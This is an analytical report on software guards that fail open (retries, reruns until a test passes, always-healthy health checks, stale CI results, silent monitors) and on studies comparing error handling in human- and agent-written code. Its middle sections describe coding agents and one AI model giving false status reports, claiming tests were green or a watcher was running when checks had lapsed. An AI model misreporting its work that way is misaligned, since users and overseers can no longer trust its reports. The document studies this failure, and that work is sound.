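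Retries may also cause missing verdicts. When a service fails half its requests and each caller retries up to three times, the service receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 times its normal load, and the effect compounds if several services in a chain retry. In a simulated chain of five services, with a fault affecting three of them, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries and 41.5% succeeded with them, because the retries took up capacity that new requests needed. The simulation leaves out much of what happens in real networks, but if a guard depended on such a chain, retries meant to obtain a verdict would raise the share of missing verdicts from 44.6% to 58.5%.

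### Rerunning a guard until it passes

Developers often rerun the tests that guard a release when they suspect a failure was a fluke. This is harmless if the first run crashed without producing a result. But if the first run finished and blocked the release, each rerun gives a bad change another chance to pass.

If a bad change passes 5% of runs, perhaps because its bug appears only when two events happen in a certain order, it will fail all of five independent runs with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It therefore has about a 23% chance of passing at least one. In general, a change that passes a single run with probability *p* passes at least one of *n* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

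This isn't failing open in the strict sense, because the guard reaches a verdict every time and the rule around it discards the unwelcome ones. The rule exists because good changes also fail by chance. If they do so 10% of the time, three possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Bad changes that get through | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 5% | 10% |
| Run up to five times and accept any pass | 23% | 0.001% |
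| Run five times and require at least three passes | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Repeating a check can make a guard more reliable if the rule counts failures as well as passes. Accepting a change when at least one run passes nearly eliminates false blocks, but lets through more than four times as many bad changes as a single run.

The 23% figure holds only if every bad change has the same 5% chance of passing on each run. A bug that makes the tests fail every time won't get through on any rerun. If half of the bad changes have bugs like that and the other half pass 10% of the time, one run still lets through 5% on average, but five runs let through about 20%.

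Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times and doesn't block the build if any rerun passes, as Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*. With up to six runs, a bug that the test misses 5% of the time would get through about 26% of the time.

Haben and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive builds and found that unreliable tests had caught more than a third of the new faults, so ignoring a test because it sometimes fails for no reason risks missing real faults. But they counted a fault as real only if the test failed on every rerun, so we can't tell from their data how many real faults were missed because a rerun happened to pass.

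Reruns are common elsewhere too. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected build records from 1,960 Java projects. Developers had rerun 52,610 builds, not counting those that had only been waiting for approval, and 68% of these gave a different result with the same code. More than 10,000 needed at least two reruns before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20. A bad change with a 5% chance of passing each run has a 66% chance of passing at least once in 21 runs (the first run and 20 reruns).

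Most of these reruns probably passed good changes that an unreliable test had failed. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a Google finding that unreliable tests accounted for 84% of the cases in which a passing test began to fail. Ge and Zhang's figures do not separate these good changes from bad changes that passed a rerun by chance.

### A running process and a working service

A health check is a request that one program sends to another, usually every few seconds, to find out whether it is working. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services, has one check for whether a process is alive and another for whether it is ready to receive traffic. *Signalling Health for Improved Kubernetes Microservice Availability* (2025) explains that, by default, Kubernetes acts after three failures in a row. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, also calls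 for a "smoke test" that carries out a real operation from start to finish, such as registering an agent and then finding it.

A programmer who wants a health check to cover the database might write this:

```python
@app.get("/health")
def health():
    try:
        database.query("SELECT 1")
    except DatabaseError:
        log.warning("database check failed")
    return {"status": "healthy"}
```

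The last line comes after the `try` block, so it runs whether or not the query succeeded. Suppose a deployment script starts a new version of the service, waits for "healthy", and then shuts down the old version. If the new version has the wrong database password, the query raises an exception, the function returns "healthy", and the script replaces a working service with a broken one.

The health check function has to send an error status such as 503, because returning the word "unhealthy" from the `except` branch might not be enough. Kubernetes treats any HTTP status from 200 to 399 as success, and most web frameworks send 200 unless the programmer sets another.

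Some health checks, however, should ignore the database. Kubernetes restarts a process that fails its liveness check, but a restart doesn't repair a database. Checking other services can also cause an outage. *Signalling Health* mentions an incident at DoorDash, a delivery company, in which readiness checks failed because another service had become slow. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, describes a health check whose database query blocks the whole service until it finishes. A check that looks only at the process may therefore be suitable for deciding whether to restart a service, but not whether to release it.

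*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that drew the wrong conclusion from a narrow check. The agent had rebuilt a plugin that was hanging when the program OpenCode started. It tested the plugin alone, with a stand-in for OpenCode's services, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung again on the next try.

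### A start-up check that lets the program start

Programs often load what they need once, when they start:

```python
blocked_users = set()
try:
    blocked_users = load_blocked_users()
except DatabaseError:
    log.warning("could not load blocked users")

start_server()
```

If the database is down for two seconds when the server loads the list, the server starts with an empty set and admits every blocked user. The server doesn't reload the list when the database recovers, so the guard stays open until the next restart, which could be weeks away. Even a correct health check won't reveal this, because by then the database query succeeds. The smallest fix is to delete the `try` and `except` lines, so that the server does not start without the list.

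A start-up step can also finish without an error when it hasn't done its work. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them when the server started, and told the user that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so it ran none of them. The missing tables caused visible errors, but if a routine skipped a list of blocked users in the same way, the server would appear to work normally.

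### A result from an earlier version

A passing result may be genuine but out of date:

```python
if ci.latest_result("main") == "passed":
    deploy("main")
```

Here `ci` is a continuous integration system, which tests each change to a project's code, and "main" is the current version of that code. If someone changes the code after the last completed test run, the program deploys the new code based on a result for the old code. If the testing system broke last week, the latest result is still "passed" and will stay that way until someone repairs the system. The program then uses the old pass as a fallback value for the missing result. Requesting the result for the exact version being deployed solves this problem, although other monitors also need a limit on how old a result may be.

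Yang and colleagues found an agent that made the same mistake in a report. After submitting a fix, it told the user that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it showed an older version of the code. The old process was still running, and the new build had not started.

Crediting one version's result to another seems to account for a small share of agents' false claims. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them, and found 12 of this kind and 235 that overstated what the work had achieved. In a separate random sample, 162 of 435 work reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. These figures measure what agents write about their work, so they are relevant to guards only where a person or program uses such a report to decide whether to proceed.

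### Silence from a monitor

Many monitors send a message only when something is wrong. A program might then treat an empty inbox as permission to continue:

```python
if not monitor.alerts():
    continue_rollout()
```

A crashed monitor sends no alerts, just like a working monitor that finds no failures. Suppose one build in five fails, and the monitor is down 10% of the time but otherwise catches every failure. Out of 1,000 builds, 800 succeed and 20 fail while the monitor is down. None of these 820 builds produces an alert, so 2.4% of the builds without alerts have failed. If the monitor is always down, that share rises to 20%, the same as with no monitor.

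The usual precaution is a "heartbeat", a regular message to show that the monitor is still running. But a program can send heartbeats from one thread while the thread that does the work is stuck. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their state, therefore has an optional counter that goes up only when the agent completes a step of work.

Monitors that schedule their own next run have a further weakness:

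```python
def watch():
    report(ci.latest_result("main"))
    schedule(watch, minutes=10)
```

If the testing system is unreachable even once, the first line raises an exception, so the second line doesn't schedule the next run and the watcher never runs again. Scheduling the next run first would avoid this.

### The build watcher that had stopped

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a watcher that stopped repeatedly while the model kept reporting that it was running. Before the model's release, someone at Anthropic asked it to look after several pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It was supposed to watch their test results and fix any failures until the changes were ready to merge. The model said in its status updates that it was "babysitting" the changes, but the user kept finding failures that it had not mentioned. When challenged,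 the model gave a different explanation each time:

| Turn in the session | The fault | What the model had reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1330 | The passing result came from before another change had landed | The tests were "green" |
| 1525 | The helper agents that were supposed to keep checking had exited after one exchange | It was babysitting the changes |
| 1682 | The watcher was reading the wrong source of test results | Failed tests were "pending" |
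| 2740 | A scheduled wake-up had lapsed several turns earlier | The watcher was "running" |

The model wrote at turn 1525 that it had been treating "agent spawned" as "agent watching". A successful start showed only that the helpers had started, and they exited soon afterwards without an error message. The model then moved the job to its main session, where it had to schedule a new wake-up after each check. Those checks also stopped after the conversation turned to another subject.

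The third fault is the hardest to detect from outside, because that watcher was running and making regular checks. Neither a heartbeat nor a counter of completed checks would have shown anything wrong.

The model had also saved a rule about proper monitoring in its notes, and Anthropic reports that the model broke it several times. It wrote the status updates as ordinary text, and apparently nothing linked them to the watcher's state. If a program had printed the time of the last completed check, the user could have seen that the checks had stopped.

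This is a case of false assurance with no known harmful action, since Anthropic does not report that any failing change was merged. It is one of five examples the company chose from problems its staff flagged in about 5,600 sessions, so it is weak evidence of how often such lapses occur. They are not confined to this model. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents operate software, includes a case in which an agent did not keep monitoring a server it had to watch. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises against using Claude Code's scheduled loops for security monitoring or anything that needs exact timing.

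The user didn't learn that the watcher had lapsed until they asked the model, "are you actually babysitting?" and it said no. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found a similar gap across 37 tasks. Agents correctly answered 93.6% of direct questions about the state of their work, but a reader who had only their progress reports could answer 52% of them.

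## What studies of human-written error handling found

Researchers have counted how often human programmers discard errors, a practice that predates AI agents. The counts cover *error handlers*, the code that runs when an operation fails, such as the `except` branches in the earlier examples. They don't separate guards from other code, so they show how common careless error handling is overall, but not how often human-written guards fail open.

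### How often programmers discard errors

The largest count comes from Java, whose handlers are called `catch` blocks. Kery, Le Goues and Myers (2016), in *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*, used a database of nearly eight million projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They left out test code and sorted the remaining 12.25 million blocks by content:

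| What the block does | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4% |
| Only prints details of the error | 10% |
| Only writes to a log | At least 10% |
| Only returns, with or without a value | 5% |

The first three rows are swallowed exceptions, which make up about a third of all blocks. GitHub holds students' homework as well as serious software, and some of these blocks are harmless. *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling*, a study of 32 Java programs, found "very good use cases" for empty blocks, despite the common advice never to write them. For example, a program that fails to delete a temporary file can often carry on. But Kery and colleagues thought reasonable uses were unlikely to explain so many empty blocks.

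They also found that 26% of the exceptions programmers caught were of the general type `Exception`, which covers most of what can go wrong in a program. In a sample of 50 blocks that caught `Exception`, the most common situation was a call to a web server or database, with one handler for every possible failure. The `try` block around `may_delete` has the same form.

In C, the caller of a function can ignore an error code without writing a handler at all:

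```c
int write_block() {
    return -EIO;      /* the disk could not store the data */
}

void save_file() {
    write_block();    /* the result goes nowhere */
}
```

In *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues (2008) measured how often this happens in all of Linux's file systems and three major groups of its storage drivers. Their analysis program found every function that could create one of 34 common error codes, then followed each code up the chain of callers until it reached a function that did not pass it on. If that function stored the code and tested it in an `if` statement, the program counted the error as checked, even if the `if` branch did nothing useful.

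Even under this lenient rule, 1,153 of 9,022 calls (13%) dropped the error code. That count excludes 39 false alarms that the researchers identified by hand.

Callers dropped the error code in 4% of calls that read data, but in 20% of calls that wrote data or waited for a write to finish. For three functions that report failed writes, the share was between 64% and 76%. Luu wrote in a blog post that the study found errors "weren't checked most of the time", which is true of those three functions but not of the 9,022 calls as a whole.

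Gunawi and colleagues used fault injection on NFS, which lets one computer keep its files on another, to see what a dropped error code could do. A client changed data and asked the server to make sure that the change had reached the disk, and the researchers made the disk write fail. The server's code ignored the results of all three steps that could have reported the failure, so the client received no error. If a script copied a file to such a server, made the same request and then deleted the original, it could destroy the only good copy even if the script itself had no bugs.

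*Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* applied a more precise method to five Linux file systems and the code they share, and found 312 bugs. In some of them, a later result overwrites an error code before anything has checked it, a kind of bug not included in the 13%.

### What mishandled errors led to

Many discarded errors do no damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) looked for the causes of failures that had already happened. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They called 48 of these catastrophic because all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system.

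In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had detected an error that it could have survived, and then handled it wrongly. Among the other 150 failures, the share was only 25%. The catastrophic failures break down as follows:

| What went wrong | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler shut everything down over a minor error | 8% |
| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
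| Some other mistake that would have shown up as soon as a test ran the handler | 23% |
| A complex mistake in the handler | 34% |
| No mishandled error | 8% |

One of the ignored errors was in HBase, a database that splits a section of a table in two when the section grows too large. HBase had already removed its record of the old section when a file system error stopped the split. The handler wrote "split failed" to the log and the program carried on. The data was lost because HBase had no record of the old section and had not created the new ones. The developers fixed the bug by retrying the split.

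The 8% of cases in which the handler shut everything down are closer to failing closed than to failing open. In HDFS, for example, a handler was supposed to stop a storage machine if its software version was incompatible with the central server's. But it caught every kind of error, so a brief fault in the central server brought down every storage machine. The 92% includes cases like this, so it does not count only programs that carried on when they should have stopped.

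The sample behind the 92% contains only failures and leaves out errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the figure doesn't mean that most handlers are bad. To look at handlers directly, Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a checker that searches Java programs for the three simple mistakes at the top of the table. In nine widely used systems with a total of 36,745 handlers, it found 121 bugs and 379 "bad practices", whose consequences the researchers couldn't determine, and raised 115 false alarms.

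Of the 500 bugs and bad practices that Aspirator found in the nine systems, 455 were ignored errors, or about 1.2% of the handlers. In the GitHub data, at least 22% of handlers were empty or only wrote to a log, about 18 times the rate in the nine systems. Part of the gap must come from the software, since the nine systems were mature and their developers already used other bug-finding tools. The rest comes from the counting rules, because Aspirator skipped errors about missing files, errors during shutdown, and empty handlers followed by code that dealt with the problem.

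Most of the problems Aspirator found seem to have been real. The researchers reported 171 cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

### Why the handlers are weak

Error handlers run far less often than the code around them, even in tests. Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, measured how much of the code in 27 long-established Java libraries ran during the libraries' own tests. The median was 82% for all code, but their figures for individual libraries give a median of 45% for code in `catch` blocks. The tests of DBCP, a library for managing database connections, ran 92% of the code in its `try` blocks and 3% in its `catch` blocks.

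Those tests were better than their coverage suggests. Lima and colleagues planted 12,331 faults in code that raises or handles exceptions, and the tests detected 68% of them. But tests can't detect a mistake in a handler they never run, and nearly a quarter of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that would have failed the first time anyone ran them.

*How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior* (Marcilio and Furia, 2021) examined 1.12 million tests from 1,157 popular Java projects. Only 13% of the tests were written to cause an error, and about a third of the projects had no such test.

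Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, also counted errors that tests were not written to cause. They recorded every exception raised during the tests of 25 Python systems. Of the 5,372 functions the tests reached, 79% never raised an exception, though many of those may not have needed to. Among the functions that did, the median function raised an exception in one call in ten. For example, Python's calendar library has a function that rejects any month outside the range 1 to 12. Its tests called the function 221 times and triggered the rejection three times.

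Programmers may also think that an error is impossible. Yuan and colleagues found this in HBase:

```java
try {
    t = new TimeRange(timestamp, timestamp + 1);
} catch (IOException e) {
    // Will never happen
}
```

`TimeRange` raises an exception if the end of the range comes before the start. This can happen even when the end is set to the start plus one, because a computer stores such a number in a fixed amount of space, and adding one to the largest number that fits gives the lowest negative number. Swallowing the exception could have lost data, and HBase's developers later changed the handler.

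Even a programmer who expects an error may not know what to do about it. A comment in one of the Linux file systems reads: "Error, skip block and hope for the best." Gunawi and colleagues found evidence that programmers often ignored errors deliberately. About three-quarters of the dropped error codes came from functions whose callers ignored the code more than half the time, which is hard to explain as a series of accidents. In one case, 53 of 54 callers ignored it, and the researchers thought this might be safe. In another, the file system ext3 ignored failed writes because it had no way to recover from them.

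A file system that can't write to a disk may have no good option, but a guard that can't determine whether an action is safe can nearly always block it. The programmer writing the handler has to recognise that it belongs to a guard, though, which may not be obvious if the error comes from a distant part of the program. In the Linux file systems, callers dropped 6% of error codes from functions in the same file and 16% of those from other modules, possibly because the programmers knew little about what those codes meant. In CloudStack, a program for managing cloud servers, one handler contained no code, only the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

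Java's compiler also gives programmers a reason to write empty error handlers. For many kinds of error, it rejects the code unless the programmer either writes a handler or declares that the function passes the error on to its caller. Passing the error on leaves every caller with the same problem, while an empty `catch` block is enough to make the code compile. When Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own source code, they found five empty handlers that they had written only so that the code would compile.

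Eclipse, a popular editor for Java, can fill in an error handler that prints the error and has a "TODO" comment. Kery and colleagues suggest that some of the 10% of handlers that only print the error are defaults that programmers never replaced.

The compiler's rule seems to get programmers to notice errors, but it can't make them respond well. In the failures that Yuan and colleagues examined, the programmers had checked for the error in all but one case, which was in Redis, a system written in C. Inexperience and deadlines also contribute to poor error handling. Shah, Görg and Harrold (2010) found that novice developers in industry tended to ignore exceptions because handling them was complex, and experts in a second study confirmed this. Yuan and colleagues add that new features often take priority when a release is due.

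### Why there is no human fail-open rate

None of these studies recorded whether a handler's result decided if an action could go ahead. An empty handler can be trivial or dangerous depending on what comes next. GitHub's *Empty except*, a help page for its code-checking tool, gives this example:

```python
try:
    security_manager.drop_privileges()
except SecurityError:
    pass
```

The program is supposed to give up its extra privileges before it continues. If that fails, `pass` does nothing and the program continues with all of them. A count of empty handlers does not distinguish this handler from one that ignores a leftover temporary file.

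The handlers that return a value are just as hard to classify. When the block contained only a `return`, half of the values Kery and colleagues found were `false` or `null`. Returning `false` after an error would protect the record in `may_delete`, but in a function called `has_secrets` it would let a program publish an unscanned file.

The sample of catastrophic failures is also limited because it depends on users' reports. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people notice sooner when a system wrongly refuses access than when it wrongly grants it. The sample therefore probably under-represents guards that fail open.

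It is also unclear whether the background rate overstates or understates the rate for guards. Programmers might take more care over a permission check than over a temporary file, which would make the rate lower for guards than for handlers in general. But the mistakes that do occur in guards may last longer because fewer people report them. To measure the rate for guards, researchers would have to identify the guards in a sample of programs, break something each one depends on, and record whether the action went ahead.

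The figures are still useful as a baseline for agents if the same rules are applied to similar software. Otherwise, the 18-fold difference between GitHub and the nine mature systems could easily hide or falsely suggest a difference between human and agent authors.

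## How often agent-written code hides errors

*AIRA* is the best attempt so far to apply the same rules to human and agent code. Its author, William Parris, ran one scanner over 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 from human ones, and found swallowed exceptions in about 28% of the agent files and 19% of the human files. This is fair evidence that the agents of 2025 discarded errors more often than people did. But the scanner doesn't distinguish guards from other code, so neither figure measures how often guards fail open.

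### Fifteen checks for hidden failures

Parris suspects that training rewards models for code that appears to work, and designed 15 checks to find code that hides its failures. *AIRA* gives counts for six of them from the comparison of 955 files with 955:

| What the check looks for | Agent files that failed | Human files that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safety checks relaxed outside the live system | 23 | 13 |
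| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded results presented without a warning | 43 | 45 |
| Fallback values scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Empty results that could mean "nothing" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |

Human-written files did worse than agent-written files on background tasks, and the two did about the same on the last three checks. So the scanner does not flag agent code more often on every check.

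Seven more automated checks have no published counts from this comparison. They flag functions that report success after a critical step failed, start-up code that catches a failure and continues, audit records that can vanish silently, switches that turn off safeguards, random settings in code that makes decisions, tests that cover success but not failure, and retried writes that could store the same data twice. The first two are probably the closest to failing open, so counts for them would have been useful. The remaining two checks need a human reviewer, who looks for copies of the same logic that no longer match and for outputs that nobody can trace to a source.

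*AIRA* does not define the counts in the table, but they appear to be counts of files rather than individual findings. In an earlier audit by Parris, every low-severity finding came from the check for scattered fallback values. The larger comparison produced 65 low-severity findings in agent files but only 33 failures on that check, which makes sense if a failure is a file with at least one finding.

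### How Parris matched the files

The agent files came from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The collection stops at August 1, 2025, so it covers agents that are now more than a year old.

AIDev had no human code that Parris could use, so he gathered 1,636 files from human pull requests on GitHub, leaving out any with signs of AI use. A program then selected 956 of these to match the agent files in language and size, taking at most four from any repository. The scanner skipped one of the 956.

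The scanner rates each finding as high, medium or low severity. It reported 415 high-severity findings in the agent files and 231 in the human files, or 0.435 and 0.242 per file, a ratio of 1.8. Parris had earlier run a pilot with 300 files in each group, where the ratio was 1.3. The results by language differ a good deal between the two (all figures are high-severity findings per file):

| Language | Pilot, agent | Pilot, human | Larger comparison, agent | Larger comparison, human |
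|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |

The human files in the pilot came from only 21 repositories, and Parris says a better human sample cleared up the TypeScript result. The sample can't explain the change in Python, where the human rate hardly moved but the agent rate nearly tripled, even though both samples of agent files came from AIDev.

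One reason for such swings is that the totals include every hit, even when a single file has dozens. In the pilot, one human TypeScript file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group. Without that file, the human rate for TypeScript falls from 0.32 to 0.10, and the overall ratio of agent to human findings rises from 1.3 to 2.0. The ratio is not a good basis for an estimate if one file in 600 can change it that much. *AIRA* does not report whether similar files affected the larger comparison.

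The number of files with a swallowed exception is steadier, because each file counts once. The pilot found 61 such files from agents and 43 from people, and the larger comparison found 263 and 185, a ratio of 1.4 in both cases. If all the files in the larger comparison were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between agents and people would be 4 to 12 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater, because the agent files came from 135 repositories, about seven from each, and files from the same project tend to be similar.

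### Doubts about the comparison

Parris built the scanner around the hypothesis it was meant to test. This doesn't invalidate the results, because the scanner applied the same rules to both groups and some results went against the hypothesis. But the choice of checks affects the total. Someone looking for typical human mistakes would have written different checks and might have found more mistakes in the human files.

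The severity ratings are rules of thumb, and they strongly affect the headline figure. In Parris's earlier audit, 11 of the 13 automated checks each assigned a fixed rating, whatever the code was doing. An unsupervised background task, the fault on which people did worse, was always rated "medium". Counting findings of every severity equally gives 1,196 for the agent files and 914 for the human files, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. In the pilot, the human files had more findings in total than the agent files, 279 against 252.

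It is also unclear how much of each agent file an agent wrote. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, which typically changed two files and added 48 lines. The files in Parris's pilot were at least 100 lines long, so if the scanner read whole files, it probably attributed some older handlers written by humans to agents. Some "human" files may also contain unlabelled AI code. Both errors would make the groups look more alike, so the true gap could be larger than measured.

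Matching files by language and size does not ensure that they do similar work, which could also skew the gap in either direction. For example, if people used agents more for web services and less for mathematical libraries, the agent files would contain more calls that can fail and more handlers to get wrong.

### Why findings per file are not a rate for guards

Even if the comparison were perfect, its denominator would be files. Suppose that each guard that fails open produces one high-severity finding, and that the scanner also flags some code that guards nothing. Here are an invented sample of 100 human files and three invented samples of 100 agent files:

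| | Human | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 100 | 180 | 100 | 100 |
| Guards that fail open | 10 | 18 | 5 | 29 |
| Findings in other code | 14 | 25 | 38 | 14 |
| Findings per file | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Share of guards that fail open | 10% | 10% | 5% | 29% |

All three agents have 0.43 findings per file, about 1.8 times the human figure, as in Parris's data. Agent A's guards are exactly as reliable as human ones, but it writes more of them. Agent B is careless with ordinary code but not with guards. Agent C's guards are almost three times as likely to fail open as human ones. The scanner's figures are consistent with all three agents, so they don't show whether an agent's guards are less reliable than human ones.

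Agent A is a plausible case. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in AIDev and found that agents mostly did supporting work such as tests, documentation, configuration and "improved error handling". An agent that adds many error handlers has more chances to write a bad one, while a file with no handlers can't swallow an exception. *AIRA* does not report how many handlers each group had, which would have helped separate these explanations.

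Parris's earlier audit of six business systems written with AI help produced 4,120 findings, including 1,239 swallowed exceptions, in 1,643 files. The audit had no human-written code for comparison, and Parris chose those systems because the pattern had first turned up there. The scanner found nothing in four parts of the largest system, including its validation script. This hints that code that performs checks may be better than the code around it, but the evidence is only one script.

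### Broad handlers in agents' commits

In a much larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories, all signed by AI coding tools. They ran standard code-checking programs on the files before and after each commit. They counted a problem only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed, which excludes problems in old human code in the edited files.

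The most common problem was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all problems and 14.9% of those in Python. One case was in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. Claude Code had written a handler that did nothing if a metadata file failed to load, whatever the reason. The project fixed it within hours.

These figures show that agents often write broad handlers, but not what share of their handlers are broad. The percentages are shares of all warnings, so they would fall if agents left more unused variables. They are not comparable with the 26% that Kery and colleagues found in human-written Java, which was a share of caught exceptions. Dividing 41,374 by the number of commits would not give a typical rate either, because only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problem. Those commits averaged more than 17 problems each, so a small number of very large commits may account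 for much of the total.

A broad handler is also not the same thing as a fail-open guard. Pylint, the program that checked the Python code, warns about `except Exception` by default. It would therefore give the same warning for the fail-closed and fail-open versions of the `try` block around `may_delete`. It would give no such warning for this:

```python
try:
    allowed = may_delete(user, record)
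except PolicyTimeout:
    allowed = True
```

This handler is narrow and tidy, and it fails open every time the policy service is slow.

When two of the researchers inspected 99 of the reported problems by hand, about 86% were real. Liu and colleagues did not compare the commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so any "human" group would include some AI-written code. The commits removed slightly more "code smells", the general class that includes broad exception handlers, than they added (439,817 against 432,748). The team doesn't give a separate figure for removed exception handlers, so agents may have removed as many broad handlers as they wrote.

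Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared the complexity, style and security of AI-assisted and human code, among other characteristics. They had to infer which code was AI-assisted, using rules of thumb and a language model. Mistakes in that step would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

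### What pull requests and reviews add

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* examines the changes that developers made to agents' pull requests before accepting them. Developers accepted 475 of the 567 pull requests and revised 214 of those first, with bug fixes in 102. According to the study, these fixes typically improved the handling of critical errors, and agents often wrote "optimistic error handling" that did not distinguish errors a program can survive from ones it can't.

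In one example that comes very close to failing open, the agent's code printed a warning when a file operation failed and then continued, possibly with damaged data. A developer changed the warning to a fatal error.

The study did not count error-handling fixes separately, and both of its examples come from the same project. Reviewers fixed bugs of some kind in 21% of the agent's accepted pull requests, so they fixed error handling in at most 21%. The researchers did not classify the revisions to human pull requests, so this figure cannot be compared with a human one. Developers revised similar shares of the two groups, 41% of the human pull requests and 45% of the agent's.

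*Our new report* (2025), from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compares 320 pull requests with signs of AI authorship to 150 without. Gaps in error handling were "nearly 2×" as common in the AI group. CodeRabbit benefits if customers think that AI code needs more review, and it acknowledges that some of its "human" pull requests may have involved AI.

CodeRabbit's figure for error handling is only a little worse than its average across categories, since the AI group had 1.7 times as many problems of all kinds. The rates are also per pull request, not per line. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that agents' pull requests added twice as many lines as human ones, 48 against 24. If CodeRabbit's sample was similar, agents and people would have made error-handling mistakes at about the same rate per line. CodeRabbit also describes these gaps mainly as things the code lacked, such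 as null checks (tests for a missing value) and early returns, so they are evidence of missing checks more than of swallowed errors.

AIDev looks like a good source for an independent count. It includes the code changes for 33,596 pull requests from popular repositories, along with 19,450 comments that reviewers attached to particular lines. A researcher could count how many of those comments concern error handling, though interpreting the count would be harder.

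AIDev has no comparable set of human pull requests. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of how well agents test their own changes, looked for human counterparts in the same repositories but found none for 2,194 of its 3,760 agent pull requests. The agents are also unevenly represented. A proportional 10% sample of the 33,596 pull requests would include only 46 by Claude Code.

Agents' pull requests also get different reviewers from people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied repositories that had pull requests from both. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, while people wrote 44% of the comments on people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to the agent. If agents' pull requests drew more comments about error handling, the cause could be worse code or a reviewing program that comments on error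 handling often.

Rejected pull requests are even less informative. Developers rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes in AIDev by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examines 306 of the rejected fixes and identifies 14 reasons for rejection, none of which is poor error handling. But 151 of the 306 had no clear reason, and the study did not examine accepted pull requests, where a swallowed exception that no reviewer noticed would be.

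*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) has a similar limitation. It searched for commit messages in which developers blamed AI code for a problem. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of mistakes developers notice, but it can miss guards that fail open, which may go unnoticed for months.

### Missing checks and swallowed errors

Older research on code from language models found a different weakness, missing checks. In *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) gave four small models from 2024 a set of 230 Java tasks called CoderEval. The tasks came from real projects, so each had a human solution to compare with. The models wrote single functions and did not work as agents.

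The researchers listed the simple conditions that each program tested, such as whether a list was empty. They then calculated

score = (shared conditions + extra conditions) / (conditions in the human version) − 1.

If the human version tests two conditions and the model's tests only one of them, the score is 1/2 − 1 = −0.5, and the model's code counts as less robust. On average, 43.1% of the programs that compiled scored below zero, 42.9% scored zero and 14.1% scored above zero. The larger of two Qwen models had 33.9% below zero, compared with 45.8% for the smaller.

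The score reflects the number of conditions more than their quality. If the model's version in this example also tested an irrelevant condition, its score would rise to (1 + 1)/2 − 1 = 0, and it would count as equally robust. So the researchers also read 400 of the low-scoring programs. About 90% of the faults were missing conditions, most often a missing null check. Missing error handling was rare among the faults. Only about 3% of the programs had an exception handler, and the models included one about as often as humans did.

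This study therefore provides little evidence about swallowed errors, because it contained so few handlers. It does show why a count of fail-open guards should exclude missing checks. Suppose a Java program reads a user's role to decide whether to delete a record, but doesn't first test whether the user exists. If the user is missing, Java raises an exception. Unless something catches it, the program stops before the deletion, so the guard fails closed. The program could delete the record only if a handler further up swallows the exception and lets the program continue.

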